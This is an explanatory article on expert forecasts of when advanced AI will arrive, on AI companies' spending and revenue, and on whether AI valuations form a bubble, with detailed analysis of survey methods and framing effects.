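# What AI experts say about timelines, commercial hype and an investment bubble

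## Three questions: when advanced AI arrives, what it earns, and whether it is overpriced

Artificial intelligence (AI) became one of the largest investment projects in the world in the years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Researchers, company leaders, economists and investors disagree about when AI will match people across most kinds of work, how much money it will earn and how soon, and whether the companies behind it are overpriced. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, though public debate often treats them as a single dispute between believers and sceptics. AI could match human workers within five years but earn its makers little because competition keeps prices low. It could also fall short of human ability for decades and still bring in large profits as office software. Even if a company's profits are rising, whether its shares are a good purchase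 depends on their price.

### What "arrival" means

A *timeline* is a person's forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually given as probabilities by year. Most people have in mind *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches or beats people across most cognitive work, but definitions differ. *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, by Hastings-Woodhouse, quotes OpenAI's definition, a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review that language models drafted and staff at the research organisation RAND checked, lists eight definitions in circulation. One sets the bar at the best human professionals in virtually all cognitive tasks. Another, "transformative AI", requires a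 change as large as the Industrial Revolution, which forecasters often take to mean a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. The same person can therefore expect AGI by 2030 under one definition and doubt that it will ever arrive under another.

AI Impacts, a project that polls AI researchers, uses *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) in its surveys to mean unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for a lower bar, machines that match or beat an ordinary person in most jobs. Forecasts depend heavily on such definitions. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Sarma and colleagues note, the median year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap is real, because full automation also requires employers to put the machines to work. Some of it may be a *framing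 effect*, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than a change in belief.

The RAND review also separates three stages. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then businesses put it into products and workflows, and later its effects show up in productivity or employment. Productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after American factories first adopted it. AI may not take as long, since software spreads faster and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. AI researchers usually forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

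One measure of progress towards these levels is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. A five-hour horizon at 50% means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model itself may need minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at nearly five hours. In November 2026 it reported up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of tasks. The tasks are largely software work, and Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the trend may not hold for jobs with conflicting feedback and no single right answer.

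### From a forecast to a median year

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI, on some agreed definition, exists by the end of 2030, 50% by 2035, 75% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Subtraction gives the chance that it first appears in each period: 20% up to 2030, 30% in 2031 to 2035, 25% in 2036 to 2045, and 15% in the rest of the century. The remaining 10% covers later dates and "never". These chances form a probability distribution. To estimate the chance for each year, an analyst can draw a smooth curve through the four original figures.

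This forecaster's *median year* is 2035, the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. Headlines tend to report this as "AGI by 2035", although the forecaster thinks it equally likely that 2035 will pass without it. A mean year can't be calculated because the forecast includes some chance that AGI never arrives, and that outcome has no date to average.

A group's forecast is usually found by putting its members' median years in order and taking the middle one. This limits the effect of extreme answers, but it also hides them. Five forecasters with median years of 2029, 2032, 2036, 2050 and 2090 have a group median of 2036 and a mean of 2047. If the most sceptical forecaster moved from 2090 to 2300, the group median would stay at 2036, while the mean would rise to 2089.

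Some organisers instead average the probabilities for each year and use the year when the average crosses 50%. If the same five people give 80%, 65%, 50%, 25% and 10% for AGI by 2036, the average is 46%, so this method produces a date later than 2036 from the same beliefs. Other forecasts are *conditional*, meaning they hold only if a stated event happens, such as continued growth in investment. If investment then collapses, the forecast no longer applies, so it has not failed.

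### How much money is going in and coming out

*Capital expenditure*, or *capex*, is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Most of it comes from the *hyperscalers*, the few companies that build and run the largest cloud data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the 2026 capex that four of them have told investors to expect.

| Company | Guidance in January 2026 | Guidance in October 2026 |
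|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that the October total is nearly three times the level of two years earlier. In *AI Bubble*, an analysis updated in October 2026, the finance professors Landoni and Wang (2025) put the same four companies' 2025 spending at about $411 billion. They warn that the totals overstate AI spending. Amazon's figure, for example, includes its logistics business, and the companies' accounting definitions differ.

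Revenue at the companies that make the leading models is smaller but growing quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sold shares to the public in November 2026, took in $17 billion from July to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, takes these numbers from the company's filing with the US securities regulator. Growth on the previous quarter slowed to 47%, from 144%. Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. The operating loss, which excludes that charge, was $567 million. The company has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

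OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, and its figures reach the public through people who have seen what it tells investors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts its revenue for the same quarter at $10 billion, almost three times that of a year earlier. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion.

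Many reports use *annualized revenue*, or *run rate*, which projects the sales of a recent period over a full year. A growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue in any past year. Anthropic gave a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), while four times its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, which Landymore, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes as flat over two months and 20% below what the company had hoped for.

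In September the press had put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the difference to accounting rather than lost sales. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, and the $70 billion was an attempt to restate its revenue on Anthropic's basis. Ranking or adding the two companies' revenues requires putting them on the same basis first.

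Their combined total for the quarter was $27 billion, while the four hyperscalers spent more than $210 billion on capex in the same three months. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because hyperscalers have many other customers and will use the buildings and chips for years.

### Bubbles, overbuilding and disappointment

A *bubble* is a period when investors pay much more for assets such as shares than a reasonable forecast of future earnings supports. Overbuilding happens when companies build more data centres than customers will ever pay enough to use. Landoni and Wang treat the two as logically separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

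Testing for a bubble means comparing share prices with expected earnings, while testing for overbuilding means comparing construction costs with the revenue that the new capacity must bring in. Landoni and Wang make the second comparison for planned 2026 capex of about $732 billion, the midpoint of the July guidance. If the assets last ten years, sales leave a 25% gross margin and owners want a 20% annual return, the new capacity must bring in about $879 billion a year. With cost ratios from Boston Consulting Group, the requirement falls to about $261 billion a year. Both estimates treat all the capex as AI spending, although some of it is not, and they differ because of assumptions about margins and returns that nobody can yet check.

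Overbuilding and a bubble can each occur without the other. If shareholders expect a company to waste money on data centres, they will pay less for its shares, so there can be overbuilding without a bubble. Landoni and Wang think it plausible that technology shares are high today despite investors' doubts about AI spending, rather than because of enthusiasm for it.

A disappointing technology is another separate matter. The systems do less than forecasters expected, or customers find less use for them. Internet shares crashed even though the internet did not disappoint. Just before that crash, one of the two professors, fresh out of high school, put what was then a personal fortune into a single internet stock and lost nearly all of it. Overbuilding can even help users, because cables and data centres keep working after their first owners have lost money on them.

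*Hype* means public claims about AI's abilities or earnings that go beyond the evidence available when people make them. A boast made without evidence in 2023 was therefore hype even if it proved true in 2026. Hype can contribute to a bubble, but only if investors believe it and pay higher prices as a result.

### A worked valuation

Take an imaginary AI company. With probability 0.1 it comes to dominate a vast new market and is worth $10 trillion. Otherwise it ends up as an ordinary software business worth $0.5 trillion. Its expected value is

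0.1 × $10 trillion + 0.9 × $0.5 trillion = $1.45 trillion.

An investor who buys at that price has a 90% chance of losing about 66% of the money, which happens if the company ends up worth $0.5 trillion. In the other 10% of cases the stake grows almost sevenfold, so the investor breaks even on average. If these probabilities are right, the company is not overpriced.

A later crash would therefore not prove that there had been a bubble, since a crash was the most likely outcome even at a fair price. Success would not prove that the price had been fair either, since someone who paid $3 trillion and saw the company reach $10 trillion would have been lucky but would still have overpaid.

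A price of $1.45 trillion would be too high if it were based on too high a probability of the large outcome. If the true chance were one in twenty rather than one in ten, the company would be worth $0.975 trillion, and the price would be almost 50% above its value. The argument about overpricing can therefore depend entirely on a difference in probability that nobody can observe directly.

The 0.1 also combines a view about technology with a view about business. One investor might give AGI a 50% chance of arriving in time and this company a 20% chance of capturing the profits if it does. Another might put those chances at 12.5% and 80%. Both get 0.1 and would pay the same price, although the first thinks AGI is four times as likely to arrive in time.

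This calculation makes the price look better than it should because it leaves out delay and risk. If investors want a return of 10% a year, $1.45 trillion is worth about $0.90 trillion today if it arrives in five years, and about $0.56 trillion if it arrives in ten. Timelines are therefore one of several inputs to the price, and risk is another. Ten such bets with unrelated outcomes would partly offset one another, but AI companies may well succeed or fail together, so cautious investors will pay less for them.

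### Who counts as an expert

Hastings-Woodhouse observes that it is unclear what qualifies anyone to forecast when AGI will arrive, because experience with frontier models and a good forecasting record could both help. The researchers who build and test AI systems are the obvious experts, and they have the experience. *Superforecasters*, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, have the forecasting record but often lack the experience. Neither group has a track record of forecasting AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

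Judging what advanced AI will earn takes other kinds of knowledge. Company executives see the sales figures first, but they also have products and shares to sell. Economists who study how technologies spread know more about the delay between an invention and its profits. Sometimes the right expert is an accountant. Mills relied on Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, to explain how two companies could record the same kind of sale differently. Researchers don't learn from building models what customers will pay once rivals have caught up. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, contract discounts and price cuts on new model versions reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million, according to the filing that Nolan describes.

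Investors, financial economists and central bankers are the experts on share prices. Their training covers discount rates, debt and earlier manias, but it gives them no special insight into whether AI models will keep improving. Judging what a company is worth is also a different skill from judging when its share price will fall. Michael Burry, an investor famous for foreseeing the American mortgage collapse of 2007, bet against two AI-related companies and wound down his fund in 2025. He wrote that his estimate of value was "not in sync with the markets".

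## One-off surveys of AI researchers

The newest large survey of AI researchers gives no date for AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed answers given in June and July 2024 by 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers. Of these, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The survey did not define AGI, and respondents could agree whether they expected it in 2028 or 2300. O'Donovan's team is wary of forecasting questions because it thinks they treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hide how uncertain and divided they are.

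The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked its community how likely scaling up current approaches was to produce AGI. In the results, published in March 2025, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey had 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics and a fifth students (AAAI, 2025). Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. A little over 55% answered those on reasoning, but only 36%, or about 170 people, answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, so the 76% may be based on far fewer than 475 answers. The question also didn't ask when AGI would arrive, and someone can expect scaling to fail but a new method to succeed within ten years. "Current approaches" meant those of 2024 and early 2025, and the phrase covers different systems each year.

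The main source of dates is AI Impacts, which in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 polled authors from leading AI conferences. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, cited the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey, and no later one with dates seems to have appeared. The often-quoted median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) therefore comes from answers given in October 2023. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 2050 from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same experts repeatedly and uses its own definition of AGI.

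### The surveys behind the dates

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. They asked each person for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, in Müller and Bostrom's looser sense of the term.

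The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 overall, 2040 among people at the AGI conferences and 2050 among the most-cited authors. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, because 65% of its members answered, against 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. Its members also knew the researchers running the survey, who had organised or hosted both conferences. The overall median therefore leans towards the group with the highest response rate. The mean was 2081, far later than the median, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000. Seven people answered "never" to the 50% question and 28 to the 90% question, and the averages exclude those answers.

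Older polls that Müller and Bostrom collected show how much forecasts depend on who was polled. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of 123 voters said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said machines never would. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave machines a 50% chance of doing Nobel-level research by 2045.

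AI Impacts tried to avoid hand-picked groups by writing to every author it could reach who had recently published at certain venues. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, the major machine learning conferences (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Each round had two questions about human-level AI. One was about HLMI, which covers every task, and the other was about "full automation of labor", which applies the same standard to every occupation.

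| Survey date | Replies | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | rate somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

The all-tasks date hardly moved in six years and then came forward by 13 years in little more than a year. The wider sample does not explain the jump, because authors from the two original conferences answered much like the rest. Dates for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or finding a security flaw in software, moved far less. For the 32 tasks in both rounds, the 50% year came forward by one year on average, partly because respondents already expected most of these tasks within about ten years and had less room to shift. But of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 now had later dates than they did then, even though the all-tasks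 date was earlier.

### How thousands of answers become one year

Each respondent supplies three points, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace and colleagues turn these into a smooth curve, F<sub>i</sub>(t), which gives the chance that respondent i assigns to the event by year t. They take the curve from the gamma family, whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers, and choose the numbers that make the squared gaps between stated and fitted probabilities as small as possible. Then they average the curves of all n respondents at each year:

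F(t) = [F<sub>1</sub>(t) + F<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + F<sub>n</sub>(t)] / n

The published year is the one in which F(t) reaches 50%, so "the typical researcher expects HLMI by 2047" misdescribes it.

A curve with two adjustable numbers cannot always pass through the three points a respondent gives. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, describes a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski redrew the curves to pass through all three points, the combined result barely changed.

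The choice of average makes more difference. If two forecasters give 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first forecaster drops to 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%. A geometric mean of the odds would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%, but it doesn't work on this survey, because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0 or 1 in any given year, and a single such curve pulls the whole average close to 0 or 1. Adamczewski chose the median probability at each year, though he had very low confidence that this was an improvement. He also merged the tasks and occupations answers into a single forecast.

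| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the occupations result gives 2110, while the published paper gives 2116. He prefers to quote the last row as a range, 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, rather than as one median year. But the merged row makes respondents' beliefs look more consistent than they are, because it combines answers to two questions that they treated very differently.

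Even a range doesn't show how much respondents disagree. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The split is starker on the occupations question, where answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, and the average falls in the gap between. The published confidence band is narrower around the 2023 curve than around the 2022 curve because the 2023 sample was larger, as Grace and colleagues point out, so the narrowing is not evidence of growing agreement.

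### Four versions of one question

AI Impacts split its respondents at random in two ways. Some were asked about all tasks and others about all occupations. Separately, half were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years, while the other half were given fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. Adamczewski gives the median answers before any curve fitting.

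| | Respondent names the year | Respondent names the probability |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| All occupations | 10% within 40 years, 50% within 70 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Researchers' estimate of the probability of human-level AI by 2043, twenty years after the survey, was thus 50%, 30% or 2%, depending on which version of the question they saw. Respondents were randomly assigned to versions, so differences between the groups cannot account for gaps this large.

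Respondents put the date when machines can do every occupation about 70 years after the date when they can do every task. This gap is hard to defend as a considered opinion, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues offer deployment time as part of the explanation, but it can account for the gap only if respondents ignored AI Impacts' instruction to both groups to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

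The order of the questions is a more plausible cause of the gap. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents did the same for four specific ones: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, so the hardest cases were fresh in mind when they reached the main question. People who got the tasks version were not asked these questions first, and only they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap.

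Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that pace forward, as a rough cross-check, gives a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far from the 93 years from the question about occupations. The projection supports the earlier date only weakly, because it ignores any acceleration and treats each area separately.

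Asking for the probability by a given year, rather than the year for a given probability, has a smaller but steadier effect, and it led to later dates in all three published rounds. In the 2023 survey, after curve fitting, the 50% point for all tasks was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 for people who named probabilities. The effect also appears for a single job. When asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to replace a retail salesperson, 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier. Respondents who were given 2043 and asked for the probability gave a median of only 50%.

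A likely reason is that people asked to name the years for 50% and 90% have to assume the machines will arrive, while people given a year can answer 0%. People unsure of their answer may also spread their replies across whatever scale they see, which would explain the run of round numbers. However, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used both forms to ask AI researchers and the public when AI would have subjective experience, and found no significant difference between the two forms.

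Because the wording stayed almost the same from round to round, changes over time are more trustworthy than any single date. The 2023 shift holds up under a strict comparison, since even the later of its two forms gave a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

### Conference authors and AI safety leaders

In 2023 only 7.6% of conference authors surveyed said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and neighbouring fields, polled people whose work is closely tied to the question. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median year of 2033 for AGI. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and none was later than 2045.

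The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, told people to consider feasibility, not adoption, and asked for the year with a 50% chance. AI Impacts' closest equivalent is the version of its occupations question that asks people to name the year. Its median was 70 years, or 2093, which is 60 years later than the safety leaders' median. Part of this gap must come from the definition, because the last tenth of jobs may be much the hardest to automate, and part from the 28 months of progress between the surveys. But when AI Impacts asked about tasks in the same form, the median was 2043, only ten years later than the safety leaders'. The framing effect is so large that nobody can tell from these surveys how far the two groups disagree.

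A poll of safety leaders would lean towards early dates whether or not those dates are right, because people who think AGI is a century away rarely choose careers in AI safety. The organisers acknowledged that their sample was self-selected. The narrow spread of answers doesn't count for much either, because the respondents read one another's work and go to the same meetings, so their 59 answers carry less information than 59 independent ones. They may also know more about the newest systems than the average conference author, but the poll offers no way to separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of selection.

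### Who replies, and whether they can forecast

About 85% of the researchers invited to the 2023 AI Impacts survey did not respond, which could have biased the results substantially. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary of the results, objected that researchers who are unworried about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. A 15% response rate is not unusual for a mass mailing. AI Impacts cites a review that puts the expected rate at about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and contrasts its own 15% with 4% for O'Donovan's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire out of 99,516 invited, while the 4% counts only the 4,260 included in the analysis. AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who entered an answer, and 14% reached the last question.

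It matters more whether those who replied think differently from those who did not. AI Impacts paid people $50 and sent many reminders, and its invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who started in 2023 finished, so few people quit after seeing the questions. However, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely, and since they expected HLMI sooner, correcting for their lower participation would make the forecast date earlier.

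Some researchers decline to take part because they object to the surveys themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking for a probability of human extinction itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined its survey to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned unwelcome consequences of such research. AI Impacts replies that people with strong motives on either side are too few to change the results. Its best evidence is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median risk of extinction, 5%, as everyone else. This answers the concern well for the extinction estimates, but it doesn't show that the forecast dates are free of the same bias.

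One defender of the survey, in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, thought a threefold difference in response rates between worried and unworried researchers was implausibly large. A twofold difference is easier to imagine. Suppose researchers who expected HLMI within 20 years were twice as likely to reply as those who expected it later. In the group that named years, the median reply was 20 years and 85% of replies were 50 years or less. The true median would then be at about the 63rd percentile of the replies, somewhere between 20 and 50 years. That could be a serious error, but rewording the question changed the answer by at least as much, with no change in who replied.

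Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers could forecast badly. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI and not in prediction, that specialists in many fields forecast badly, and that the framing effects count against accuracy. They respond that researchers know the technology and its past pace better than most people, and that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly close. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, such as when a question's wording shifts a whole group's answers by decades. The accuracy of the surveys' forecasts for nearer milestones is a better test of skill than the size of the sample.

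AI Impacts also argues that governments have to act on guesses about AI anyway, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. It still calls the survey results rough estimates. Before running their survey, Müller and Bostrom worried that predictions of human-level AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. Their own respondents' median was about 27 years away, and the 2023 figure was 24, but AI Impacts' 2016 respondents put it 45 years away.

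## Panels and platforms that repeat the same forecast questions

AI Impacts contacts a new list of researchers for each survey, so changes in its median date may partly come from different people answering. Two other projects repeat the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It sends the same people a new set of questions about once a month and returns to old ones later. Metaculus, a forecasting website, keeps a question open for years and lets anyone answer it or revise an earlier answer. Sarma and colleagues think a fixed panel may help distinguish real changes of belief from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence.

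### Who sits on the panel

LEAP began in June 2025, and 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) wanted people governments would be likely to consult, so they invited highly cited researchers, staff at AI companies, leading economists and researchers at policy institutes.

| Group | People | Who they are |
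|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors |
| AI industry | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Policy researchers | 119 | many work at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND |
| Superforecasters | 60 | most came in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament |
| Public | 1,400 | mostly diligent participants in earlier studies, weighted to match the US population |

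The institute's expanded list of candidates had 4,013 names, and 280 of those people, or 7%, completed a survey. Others joined on a colleague's recommendation. Such a low response rate again leaves room for bias, but the institute knew enough about its invitees to check for some of it. Of those who answered the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on the risks of AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff at the leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to the effective altruists' answers and more to the lab staff's, and the main results barely changed. This weighting corrects only for traits that the institute recorded, so it would not correct for a tendency for more enthusiastic economists to join, for instance.

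Experts who answer every survey earn $2,000 a year and superforecasters earn $1,000, while members of the public earn $8 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts were still answering in the second round. That number fell by only about 4% before the third.

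### From a question to a score

Each survey has five or six questions. Some ask for a probability, such as the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, which the median expert put at 60%. Others ask about a quantity, such as the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI. For these, panellists usually give three estimates, with what they think is a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, respectively, that the true value is lower. They also give their reasons.

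Before anyone answers, the institute states whether it will settle the question from published data or by polling the panel when the time comes. It then pays prizes under scoring rules that reward people for stating what they believe. With the Brier score, a common rule of this kind, the penalty for a yes-or-no forecast is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% raises the expected penalty to 0.30.

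Prizes are a weak incentive for forecasts about 2050 because nobody will collect them for decades. Murphy and colleagues plan to find the panellists who do best on near-term questions and look at their long-term forecasts. Nobody yet knows whether skill at near-term forecasting carries over to long-term forecasting.

In the early waves, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The median expert also expected AI to score 75% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics doctoral student several days, and the median member of the public expected 50%. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts AI's score at 94% by September 2026. The median expert expected private AI investment to double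 from its 2024 level to $260 billion in 2030. That data series excludes listed companies' spending on their own data centres, so it can't be compared with the hyperscalers' capex.

Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers on the panel gave similar answers, and the differences between them were rarely statistically significant.

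### Disagreement between experts and doubt within each one

Murphy and colleagues split the variation in forecasts into two parts with a standard formula:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours and another expects 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each expert's own variance is 25. The two forecasts are each 5 points from their average of 15%, so the variance between them is also 25. Half of the total variance therefore comes from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

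The real panel's results were almost the same. Across all the questions that asked for a range, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49%. On working hours in 2030, a quarter of experts gave a central forecast of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. A typical expert's own range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, was 9% to 28%, about as wide as the spread between experts. If all the experts agreed on a central forecast, around half of the variance would remain.

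The exact split depends on the shape assumed for each expert's curve, because three figures don't determine the whole curve and rare extreme outcomes add a lot to the variance. The 51% comes from the first three waves, so it doesn't describe the AGI dates the panel gave later.

### Nine months of changed minds

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a Wave 1 question for the first time. In summer 2025 it had asked panellists how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panellist assigns probabilities to the levels, which give an expected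 score.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages cover only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters, so new respondents cannot have caused the rise. An expert who shifts 20 percentage points of probability from one level to the next level up raises their score by 0.20. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

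*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier score, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. One point on this scale separates credit cards from electricity, so the 74% includes people who changed their minds a good deal. It is surprising that 11% came to expect much less from AI over the same nine months. Some of the movement in both directions is probably noise, because few people could reproduce an old set of probabilities from memory.

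The 264 are about two thirds of the experts and superforecasters who took part in the first three waves, and those who stay may follow AI more closely than those who leave. Panellists can also see the group's results between waves and may drift towards them. The Delphi method, an older technique that Sarma and colleagues describe, encourages this drift by showing experts one another's anonymous answers and having them revise their own until they approach a consensus. In LEAP the drift would be a problem, because a panellist who copies the group looks the same as one who has learned something.

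### An 80% chance of AGI, and a date if it comes

The LEAP median of 2050 for AGI also comes from Wave 8, and it is a conditional forecast. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. Asked for the year of that agreement, assuming that it happens, the median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

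Multiplying the two answers gives the overall chance for each year:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

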